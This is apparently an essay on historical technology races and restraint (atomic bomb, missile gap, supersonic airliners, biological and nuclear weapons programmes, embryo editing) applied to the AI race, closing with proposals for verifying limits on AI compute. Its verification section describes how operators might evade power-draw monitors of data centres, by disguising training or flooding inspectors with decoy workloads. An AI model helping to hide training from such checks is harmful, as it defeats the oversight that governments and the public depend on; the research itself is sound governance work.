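In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with the help of the physicist Leo Szilárd, warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and refugees from Nazi Germany knew how capable their former colleagues were. Roosevelt approved a full bomb programme in October 1941. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP.

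In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) argues that the American race to build an atomic bomb before Germany was based on a mistake. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a large bomb programme. Its scientists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the work would have taken materials and workers away from other weapons. The leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, also could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Most of the work on the Manhattan Project came after that decision, when Germany was no longer competing.

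According to the Federation of American Scientists, British atomic scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they did little to alert the Americans, who didn't accept what they were told. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission searched the captured city of Strasbourg and found papers showing that German research was still at an early stage. Germany surrendered the following May, two months before the first American test.

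In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat writes that he joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a German bomb. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat already doubted that he was needed, but he says in the biographical study *Joseph Rotblat* that he could not be sure Germany wouldn't find a shortcut. When he learned near the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he resigned, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Belfield, he was the only scientist who left for this reason.

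Security officers forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. From conversations before and after he left, he identified several reasons others had stayed. The most common was scientific curiosity, the wish to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

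Fear of a German bomb therefore explains why the project began, but not why it continued. The fear was reasonable at first, and Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to want the bomb, given what they knew. A reader of the essay warns against hindsight, since a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons was possible in 1941. But by December 1944 the chance of that was close to zero, and the project had other purposes and a large organisation to pursue them.

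Germany had dropped the idea of a bomb for its own practical reasons and never learned how far the Americans had got. Captured German physicists, whom British officers were secretly recording, were astonished by the news of Hiroshima in August 1945. The Soviet Union knew about the American project through its spies. Stalin made the bomb a top priority that same month, and his scientists tested a close copy of the American design four years later. As premise 2 predicts, the country that followed was the one that knew of the leader's progress. The American effort to beat Germany, which was not racing, had drawn the Soviet Union into a race.

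Belfield suggests that without the scientists' advocacy, nuclear weapons might have arrived perhaps a decade later, after Stalin's death in 1953, when the prospects for international control might have been better. Belfield acknowledges that this is speculation. A later start might instead have produced two programmes at once.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. The Soviets launched the satellite Sputnik in October. A month later the Gaither Report, by a committee advising President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind.

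Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, read the secret estimates as an analyst at RAND. In a memoir quoted by Belfield, he recalls that the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. A force that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg spent his first summer at RAND working seventy-hour weeks studying the problem. He and another young analyst didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it.

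The Soviet Union had decided in 1958 not to build a large force of its first missiles. By 1961, according to Ellsberg, it had four, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Belfield dates the corrected estimate to June 1961, but the intelligence estimate that dropped the high figures is from September, after photographs from the first spy satellites had come in. It gave a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, which was still fewer than the United States had.

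The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He seems to have wanted the influence of a large force without paying for one. His bluff drew the United States into the race as effectively as a real commitment would have. As a result, his country faced a much larger American force, and in October 1961 an American official embarrassed him by announcing that the United States knew it was ahead.

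The correction didn't stop the build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. That year Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had overseen most of the programme, said that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed to build so large an arsenal. The Soviet Union began its own rapid build-up in the mid-1960s and had more ICBMs than the United States by about 1970. The two governments agreed to their first limits on missile numbers in 1972.

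Ellsberg partly blamed secrecy. The Army and Navy had doubted the high estimates, but the analysts who relied on secret Air Force figures gave those doubts little weight. The government then classified the correction so highly that few people working on the problem learned of it. It is unclear how much Kennedy ever believed in the missile gap, which he had campaigned on in 1960.

Belfield gives two shorter examples. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union produced only 93 of the type that had caused the alarm, and they could not reach the continental United States. In the 1970s the Soviet Union made the same kind of mistake. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Soviet leaders assumed, as Sakharov would have expected, that this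 was a trick and that the programme was continuing in secret. The Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### How the AI race differs

These cases don't show how often governments misjudge their rivals. When a reader pointed out that Belfield's essay concentrates on mistaken races and has little on accurate or overly relaxed estimates, Belfield replied that it was meant as a cautionary tale. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In 1945, most American atomic scientists correctly predicted that a Soviet bomb would take four or five years, but York recalls that nearly every official was astonished when it came.

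The cases show that premise 1 needs checking even when everyone in a government believes it. For years, well-informed people were certain, wrongly, that Germany was racing to build an atomic bomb and that the Soviet Union was racing to build missiles. Even the German navy laws, the firmest commitment in any of the four races, did not keep Germany building at full speed once its army needed the money. American officials who say that China won't pause are making a similar claim to one that was right about Stalin's hydrogen bomb but wrong about Khrushchev's missiles.

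Rivals in AI can see more of each other's progress than the wartime physicists could. Companies release their models and outsiders test them, which shows how far a follower is behind the leader to within a few months. No one could have measured Germany's progress toward a bomb that way in 1942. Belfield also suggests watching for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, tracking computing power and government spending, and using spies.

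But released models reveal little about a rival's plans or its unreleased systems. A hydrogen bomb needed a test that other countries could detect from thousands of miles away, which made the Fermi and Rabi pledge plausible. A developer can train a powerful model and use it internally without producing a comparable signal. Jervis also argued that the security dilemma is milder when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That is hard with AI, because a model that finds software flaws can be used to repair or exploit them, and the same data centre can support either use.

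AI also has many buyers. The General Advisory Committee could see no use for a hydrogen bomb outside war, so only a government would pay for one, and only if it feared a rival. In 2022 Belfield imagined an alarmed US government spending 0.4% of GDP a year, about $84 billion, on a rushed effort to build AGI. Four American companies forecast combined capital spending of $720–740 billion for 2026, more than eight times as much. Much of that money is for serving customers, and the companies would spend a good deal of it even if China had no AI industry. If a foreign rival turned out not to be racing, they would have one less reason to hurry, but their commercial reasons would remain.

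York's case for waiting is harder to apply to AI for a different reason. The United States could have let the Soviet Union test first because any country would have needed years to turn a successful test into an arsenal. But a developer can copy a finished AI model onto thousands of machines in days, so the margin of safety would have to come from something else, such as existing nuclear forces, which would still deter an attack unless AI could disable them.

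Battleships and missiles were dangerous mainly because a government might use them, so a state could hope to deter an attack by matching its rival's weapons. But advanced AI might cause a disaster during development, before any government decides to use it, and a second AI project offers no protection against losing control of either one.

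## Actors who declined while others went ahead

Some actors have stayed out of technology races, or dropped out, while a rival carried on. The United States gave up on supersonic airliners and biological weapons, Sweden and South Korea gave up plans for nuclear weapons, and nearly all geneticists have refused to edit the genes of future children. Most lost little by declining. In each case, either the technology was worth less than its supporters believed, or the actor had another way to get what it wanted.

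### The supersonic airliner

In November 1962 Britain and France agreed by treaty to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at about twice the speed of sound. The treaty had no exit clause, and a country that pulled out risked being sued for hundreds of millions of dollars at the International Court of Justice. This was a commitment in Schelling's sense. At first rivals followed, consistent with the race argument. President Kennedy announced an American supersonic transport, or SST, in June 1963, a day after Pan Am said it had reserved six Concordes. The Soviet Union formally began its own, the Tu-144, a month later.

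The United States was behind, so it planned to let Concorde have the early sales and then win back the market with a larger aircraft that flew at three times the speed of sound. American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde Jet* reports that the government chose a Boeing design in 1966 with wings that swung back in flight, but Boeing couldn't make it light enough to carry a profitable load and abandoned the design 22 months later. After that, the American aircraft could not enter service before 1978, six years after Concorde was due. Airlines already held options on 74 Concordes, although according to HistoryLink they had also ordered 122 of the American aircraft.

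Opposition grew as the project fell behind schedule. An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a loud boom along the ground beneath it, and after tests over Oklahoma City in 1964, 27% of residents said they could not live with it regularly. Environmental groups formed a coalition against the SST, and leading economists, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, expressed doubts about spending public money on it. Boeing had paid for its 747 jumbo jet itself but didn't want to pay even a quarter of the cost of the SST. The House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to end funding on 18 March 1971, and the Senate agreed six days later, 51 to 46.

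Supporters had warned that the United States would lose exports and technological leadership, a version of premise 3. Senator Barry Goldwater predicted that within ten years the country would no longer lead the world in building aircraft. The table gives the results. The American total comes from *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), and most of the other figures come from Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*.

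| Project | Development cost | Aircraft built | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| American SST | Nearly $1 billion | None | None |
| Concorde | At least $3.5 billion | 20 | 14 aircraft, from 1976 to 2003 |
| Tu-144 | Not known | 17 | Passenger flights from November 1977, for less than a year |

Concorde burned three and a half times as much fuel per passenger-mile as the 747, and because of its sonic boom it could fly supersonically only over oceans. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options in 1973, and only the British and French state airlines bought the plane. Britain's commitment had helped draw two rivals into a race that was not worth winning, and the treaty kept Britain in the project when rising costs made it want to leave.

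Goldwater was wrong about the next ten years, when the 747 dominated long-distance travel. The cancellation did eliminate jobs at Boeing. The company's Seattle workforce fell by more than half between early 1970 and October 1971, though a slump in aircraft orders had started the cuts. Invention & Technology also argues that Concorde brought Britain and France valuable prestige, and that the cooperation behind it helped create Airbus, now Boeing's main competitor. The United States needed these benefits less, since it already had a strong aircraft industry and had just landed people on the Moon.

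Congress knew that supersonic transports (SSTs) were noisy and burned a lot of fuel, though it could not have foreseen the rise in oil prices that helped ruin Concorde's sales. The United States was clearly better off for having stopped. It was also lucky, because with a better choice of design in 1966, the project might have been too far along to cancel. American Heritage suggests that the arguments for the SST might have prevailed if more money and jobs had been at stake.

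### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. It destroyed its stockpiles and converted the factories, keeping only research on defence. Nixon said the weapons could have uncontrollable consequences, including worldwide epidemics. He also had nuclear weapons as a substitute. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

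Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union opposed at first and accepted in 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the version that the two superpowers negotiated left out a ban on research and the on-site inspections that Britain had wanted. At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a massive expansion of its own programme, and in April 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the Soviet Union would count as a very tough government that claimed to be a dove.

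The Soviet programme eventually had 40 to 50 research and production sites. If its leaders had expected a major war, it could have begun making thousands of tons of disease agents within a year. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that the programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak, and that in 1979 anthrax leaked from a plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people nearby.

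The United States lost less than these figures suggest. The Soviet military planned to spread the agents from medium bombers, which could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for long-range missiles. The likely targets were Europe, NATO forces stationed there and China. American restraint therefore left allies and American soldiers abroad facing a danger they didn't know about. Nuclear weapons already deterred an attack on them, and an American biological arsenal would have added little. Vaccines and protective equipment would have helped more, and NATO might have bought more of both if it had known of the danger.

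The United States was slow to discover the Soviet expansion of biological weapons work. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who call American intelligence on the program in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". The breakthrough came when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989, almost 18 years after the expansion began. If biological weapons could have disarmed a country, that delay might have been fatal. Restraint was safe despite the poor intelligence because biological weapons offered so little that nuclear weapons did not.

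Washington may have encouraged the cheating. After November 1969, a double agent working for American agencies told Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The messages stopped in mid-1971, a few months before the Soviet decision. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their book that this disinformation may have led to the massive expansion of work on anthrax. But after interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that it had not influenced the wider decision to violate the convention. Both claims could be true, since the disinformation might have changed which weapons the Soviet programme made without being the reason for the programme.

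The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928, when no other country had one, and it survived repeated attempts to end it. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to shut it down, but he kept on the military officials who had run it. The United States still did better by declining to compete, even though its rival came close to never stopping.

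After the United States stopped, the Soviet Union could still use what it had learned from the American programme. Almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already discernible in that programme, and one Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design. A follower can keep using a leader's old ideas for years after the leader drops out and stops supplying new ones.

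### Sweden's nuclear option

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because many governments have valued them highly. Sweden had uranium, skilled scientists and a powerful neighbour in the Soviet Union, and its military began looking into a bomb within weeks of Hiroshima. According to Jonter (2019), *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, the government designed its civilian nuclear power programme so that the reactors could also supply plutonium for weapons. By 1955 defence scientists had concluded that Sweden could build a bomb with that plutonium, and they planned an arsenal of 100 tactical weapons, mainly for use against an invasion.

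The prime minister, Tage Erlander, favoured the plan at first, but his Social Democratic Party was split. In 1956 he persuaded its board to postpone the decision, partly because the superpowers were negotiating on disarmament. Two years later parliament paid for "protection research", officially the study of how to survive a nuclear attack, but scientists also worked on weapon designs. The postponement gave opponents time to campaign, and the research let supporters keep preparing.

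The delay favoured the opponents. Support for the bomb among Swedes fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965, while opposition rose from 36% to 69%. The armed forces also lost interest once they considered who would pay. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the money, while the air force feared losing money for its new fighter aircraft. In 1961 Erlander told his foreign minister that he now believed the bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable.

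Sweden made its own decision, but the United States influenced it. The United States sold Sweden missile technology, which gave Washington leverage, and offered cheap reactor fuel on condition that Sweden not use it for weapons. A 1960 American policy document said the United States would be prepared to help if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone. Jonter finds no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government this. Still, Swedish commanders seem to have come to believe that American nuclear weapons protected them, which made it easier for the military and the Conservative Party to give up the idea of Swedish nuclear weapons.

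Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968 as a country without nuclear weapons. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, concludes that Sweden could by then have built them within a few years. It had spent heavily on its programme, including on a reactor at Marviken that never went into operation. The Soviet Union kept enlarging its arsenal and never attacked Sweden, but it might have left Sweden alone even if Sweden had built nuclear weapons, so this doesn't show that restraint kept Sweden safe.

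### South Korea and Taiwan

Lind and Press (2025) trace South Korea's nuclear weapons programme to doubts about American protection, which arose when the Nixon administration withdrew some troops and told allies to take the main responsibility for their own defence. President Park Chung-hee started the programme in response, and his government tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States threatened to withhold money for a civilian reactor and to reconsider the whole alliance. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

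Taiwan's rival, China, had tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. *Defending frenemies*, a history of American efforts to restrain allies and partners, covers the dispute over Taiwan's own programme from 1967 to 1978. American pressure stopped the work in the late 1970s, but Taiwan later resumed it in secret. The United States forced it to shut down again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist gave the Americans the details. Taiwan had first given up the work in return for American protection, which became less certain in 1980, when the United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan to recognise the government in Beijing.

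*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that American sanctions work mainly by deterring countries from starting nuclear programmes. Most governments that depend on American trade and protection never start one because they expect to be punished. The countries that do start have the least to lose, and since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way, which makes sanctions look ineffective. Miller tests this argument with data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

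The disadvantages of declining can take decades to appear. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, thirty years after Seoul cancelled the French plant. Lind and Press note that since the early 1990s South Korea has relied mainly on promises that American forces based far from the peninsula would deter a nuclear attack. In 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol spoke publicly about South Korea's ability to build its own nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) expects that building them would trigger automatic American sanctions, end international cooperation on South Korea's nuclear power programme and probably lead China to punish the country economically.

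A government that declines to build a weapon because another country protects it has reason to reconsider whenever that protection weakens. Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, describes the traditional bargain in which the United States protects its partners and they renounce nuclear weapons. She asked 42 specialists at American universities and think tanks whether Washington should allow or help some allies to build their own. Half said views in their circles were negative, but 19 said they were positive, mixed or becoming more positive. Poland, Germany and the Nordic countries have begun debating how to replace or supplement American protection. Allen (2025), in *Sweden’s Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*, quotes the head of Sweden's armed forces as saying there was no plan to restart its nuclear weapons programme "right now".

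### Scientists who held back

In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The group feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

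Government safety rules soon slowed some of the scientists racing to make insulin in bacteria. In 1977, scientists at the University of California in San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA before the government had approved it, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one. In 1978, a Harvard team had to fly to a high-security laboratory in England to work with human genes. Their competitor Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building its insulin gene chemically, and made insulin first. Scientists who obeyed the rules lost only months, and the government relaxed the rules at the end of the decade as experience showed less danger than many had feared.

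The agreement at Asilomar did not restrain the Soviet weapons programme, which after 1972 aimed to apply the same new genetics to disease agents. It restrained scientists who cared about their reputations and grants, but these concerns carried no weight in a secret military laboratory.

Human embryo editing is a clear case of a scientist going ahead despite a call for restraint. Edits to an embryo's genes can pass to the resulting child's descendants. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to attempt this before scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. In a collection edited by Jamieson, Mazza and colleagues, David Baltimore, who helped to organise the summit, and Robin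 Lovell-Badge use human genome editing as a case study in the value and limits of scientists' statements.

The summit's statement didn't stop He Jiankui, but his work didn't set off a race. Other scientists condemned it, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced similar plans in 2019, Russia's health ministry called them premature. In Granovetter's terms, hardly anyone was willing to be second. There was also little to gain from following He, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose one without it.

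### How common refusals are

*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog article by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, surveys many more cases. By his count, states have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb with 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. Maas was also compiling a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, though many still needed investigation.

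Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they notice the weapons that exist and forget those that nobody built. They also tend to assume that projects governments abandoned would never have worked. Both mistakes make technological races look more inevitable than they are. Miller's finding also suggests that people underestimate restraint, since a country that sanctions deterred from starting a programme leaves hardly any trace.

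Other biases make restraint look more common than it is. Some apparent refusals are secret programmes that nobody has discovered. A survey in 1985 could have listed the Soviet Union among the countries that had renounced biological weapons, despite its secret programme. Other cases are failures of technology, which are weak evidence of whether anyone would decline a technology that worked. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car in the early twentieth century to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring, but the limits of batteries at the time explain it at least as well.

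AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for actors who could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many possible examples but only three that the group has investigated.

| Technology | Estimated value | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and activists opposed even small experiments |
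| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition, accidents, bans and costly regulation |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards and the norms of medicine |

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that these sums probably overstate how tempting the technologies were. Most of the gains would have gone to the public. A vaccine maker could not have charged for all the lives that a faster trial saved, nor an oil company for a cooler climate. By contrast, nearly everyone who could build advanced AI expects to keep a substantial part of its value, so these refusals are less comparable to the AI race than the totals suggest.

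The three cases show that social norms can hold back useful technologies for decades, especially when regulation backs them. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, since people blame them when something they approved goes wrong but rarely thank them when it goes well. But norms can collapse quickly. Research on geoengineering was close to taboo until the editor of a leading climate journal broke with the norm in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

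### Features the refusals share

Four features recur in the cases above where an actor declined without serious loss.

| Who declined | Value of the prize | Substitute or protector | Opposition at home | Ability to catch up later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, supersonic airliner | Less than its cost | The 747 | Environmental groups, economists and Congress | High, with the world's strongest aircraft industry |
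| United States, biological weapons | Small for a nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | Some scientists | High, with defensive research continuing |
| Sweden, nuclear weapons | Uncertain against a superpower | American protection, as commanders perceived it | Most of the public by 1965 | Within a few years |
| South Korea, nuclear weapons | High | The American alliance | Little under Park | Considerable, with a growing nuclear power industry |
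| Geneticists, embryo editing | Small for most patients | Embryo testing | Strong among scientists | High, because the methods are public |

South Korea is the most useful case for judging a high-stakes race, because its government badly wanted nuclear weapons and faced little pressure at home to give them up. It gave them up because the United States protected it and threatened to withdraw that protection. None of the actors in these cases gave up something it considered essential to its survival without a substitute or a protector. The cases therefore can't show what a government with neither would do, and they give such a government little reason to expect that declining would be safe.

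Domestic opposition worked best before a project had many dependants. It ended the SST before any aircraft existed, and it turned Sweden against the bomb while the government was deliberately putting off the decision. Verfassungsblog's survey finds that restraint was also easier when a technology would take a long time to develop, earned nothing along the way and belonged to a single institution. AI has earned money at each stage, and many companies and governments are developing it. In 2022, Maas thought public aversion to AI was absent or weak, but it has grown since then.

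Restraint by only some actors may also achieve less with AI than with older technologies. Italy reduced its own risk of a reactor accident by giving up nuclear power, whatever France did. AI Impacts points out that the danger from most past technologies grew with the number of installations, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

An actor's ability to catch up also fades unless the actor maintains it. Sweden stayed within a few years of a bomb because it kept scientists working on the problem while it decided whether to build one. By contrast, countries that stopped building nuclear power stations found it harder to return to nuclear power. Builders normally learn to make each new plant more cheaply, but they had fewer chances to learn after opposition and regulation cut the number of new plants from about 1970.

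## Agreements, guarantees and threats that change the choice

American protection, and the threat of losing it, persuaded South Korea to give up its nuclear weapons programme. Several instruments might similarly change the incentives around advanced AI in time, although premise 5 of the race argument is that nobody can. Inspections would expose a broken promise sooner, shared technology would make second place worth more, and caps would limit what anyone could gain from speed. Sabotage and export controls act on the rival directly. By early December 2026, researchers had worked out much of how to police the largest training runs. The United States and China had agreed to hold talks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but had not agreed to limit the pace of development.

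### Checking what a rival is doing

Verification shortens the detection lag, and in most of the models described earlier, a shorter lag makes restraint easier to sustain. Nearly all proposals start with hardware, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides the work into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure that supervised chips are not used for anything forbidden.

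Koopmanschap and Barten expect new chips to be traceable because so few companies can make them or the memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and governments could halt production as a last resort. Inside the data centre, inspectors would have cameras and power meters, and would rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. If they were still unsure, they could cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether this is technically possible, and leave aside the legal and commercial objections and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

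Hidden chips are the weak point. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but a separate survey of large sites had located the buildings for only 15% of them. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre by its unusually large cooling equipment if it draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and none below it. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs the same kind of cooling as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better than this public research, but a government that tried hard to conceal a site might hide 10,000 chips or more.

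How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit if every H100 ran at about 40% of its top speed.

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ | Would satellites find the site? |
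|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 790 years | No |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Probably, unless somebody concealed it |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months | Very probably, since concealment would be difficult |

Satellites could do much of the monitoring needed to enforce the highest limit, but that limit would allow much more powerful models. To enforce the lowest limit, inspectors would have to find computing clusters in buildings that look like ordinary commercial ones. Either limit would need to fall over time, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations.

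Inspectors with access to a data centre can learn something about what its chips are doing. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that power use alone could not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against operators trying to fool them. By September, Gargiulo and Kulp had run such a test in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). They measured the power draw of a single Nvidia chip ten million times a second and identified training with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training as ordinary use of a model in four ways. A detector designed to resist evasion caught three of the four at least 99% of the time.

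An operator can also make other work look like training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested five simulated workloads that trained nothing, and its detection rules labelled all five as training in at least 97% of cases. An operator who was cheating could use such decoys to overwhelm inspectors with false alarms. Two of the three rules also missed about half of the runs in which the chips trained a model without working in step. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world as another kind of evidence. This would not require a processor that both sides trusted, but the proposal is only an outline so far.

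Research is harder to monitor than hardware because a small experiment can produce a better algorithm, and one person can memorise it and take it elsewhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible checks, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but describes some as not ready to use. An agreement made now could therefore cover large data centres with some confidence, but it would have to rely on informers and spies for small clusters and new ideas.

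### Sharing technology with a follower

A leader might also give a follower technology so that it has less reason to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models a leader that keeps a follower out of the race this way. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

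In the model, two states build up knowledge of AI through research. Research costs money and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Each discovery is immediately useful and has a small chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race with a lasting reward for the winner and a lasting loss for the other. Under the deal, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

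The leader is then certain to finish first. The follower gets knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

Paying the follower to stay out would be simpler than sharing technology with it, and in some cases only payment works. But a follower that does no research and receives no technology falls further behind, until the leader no longer fears it and stops paying. A follower that foresees this will refuse the money and race from the start. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the agreement.

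The deal can fail if the follower is too close or too far behind. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only when the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. A follower one discovery behind is likely enough to win that it prefers to race. If the gap is three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when the everyday benefits of AI are large enough that the follower would keep researching however far behind it was. When those benefits are small, a distant follower gives up without any deal, as in the patent races described earlier.

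Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. In the same example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. If the reduction is only 1, the follower will accept the deal at any distance, but the leader doesn't fear a race enough to share anything.

The deal can survive even if the leader can't check whether the follower is doing secret research. A follower that cheats has to fund its own research, can't openly use what it discovers, and will be exposed if it causes an accident. Cheating isn't worthwhile when transformative AI is far off, or when accidents are likely or damaging. In a separate version, the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. Only one side's conduct is hidden in each version, so it remains unclear whether a deal could last if neither side could see the other.

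Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet draft barred other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Several countries that could have built a bomb within about ten years objected, and the final text of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Dane Swango disputes that this was a real bargain, because the United States had not committed to helping the countries that signed and was willing to help some that didn't. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help became more likely to seek weapons.

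That danger is probably greater with AI. A country with a power reactor still has to make weapons material and build a bomb, whereas a capable AI model might immediately help its new owner do AI research. The deal also offers followers nothing once the race is over. They accept it because they expect many years of shared technology first, so a government that expects somebody to reach AGI within two years has little reason to agree. The leader could also promise to share the benefits of winning, but if victory brought a decisive advantage, nobody could make the leader keep that promise.

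### Caps and ratios

Rivals can also agree on how much each may build. The best-known examples are the naval treaty that five powers signed in Washington in 1922 and the two agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in 1972.

| | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Missile agreements, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Battleships and battlecruisers: 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | Missile launchers, for five years: 1,054 on land and up to 710 at sea for the United States; about 1,600 and up to 950 for the Soviet Union |
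| Other terms | Almost no new battleships for ten years | Two anti-missile sites each, with 100 interceptors at each site |
| Means of checking | Public budgets, naval attachés and spies | Satellites, which both sides promised not to obstruct |
| Where competition moved | Cruisers and other smaller warships | More warheads on each missile |
| End | Japan withdrew, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 | The launcher limits expired in 1977; the United States left the anti-missile treaty in 2002 |

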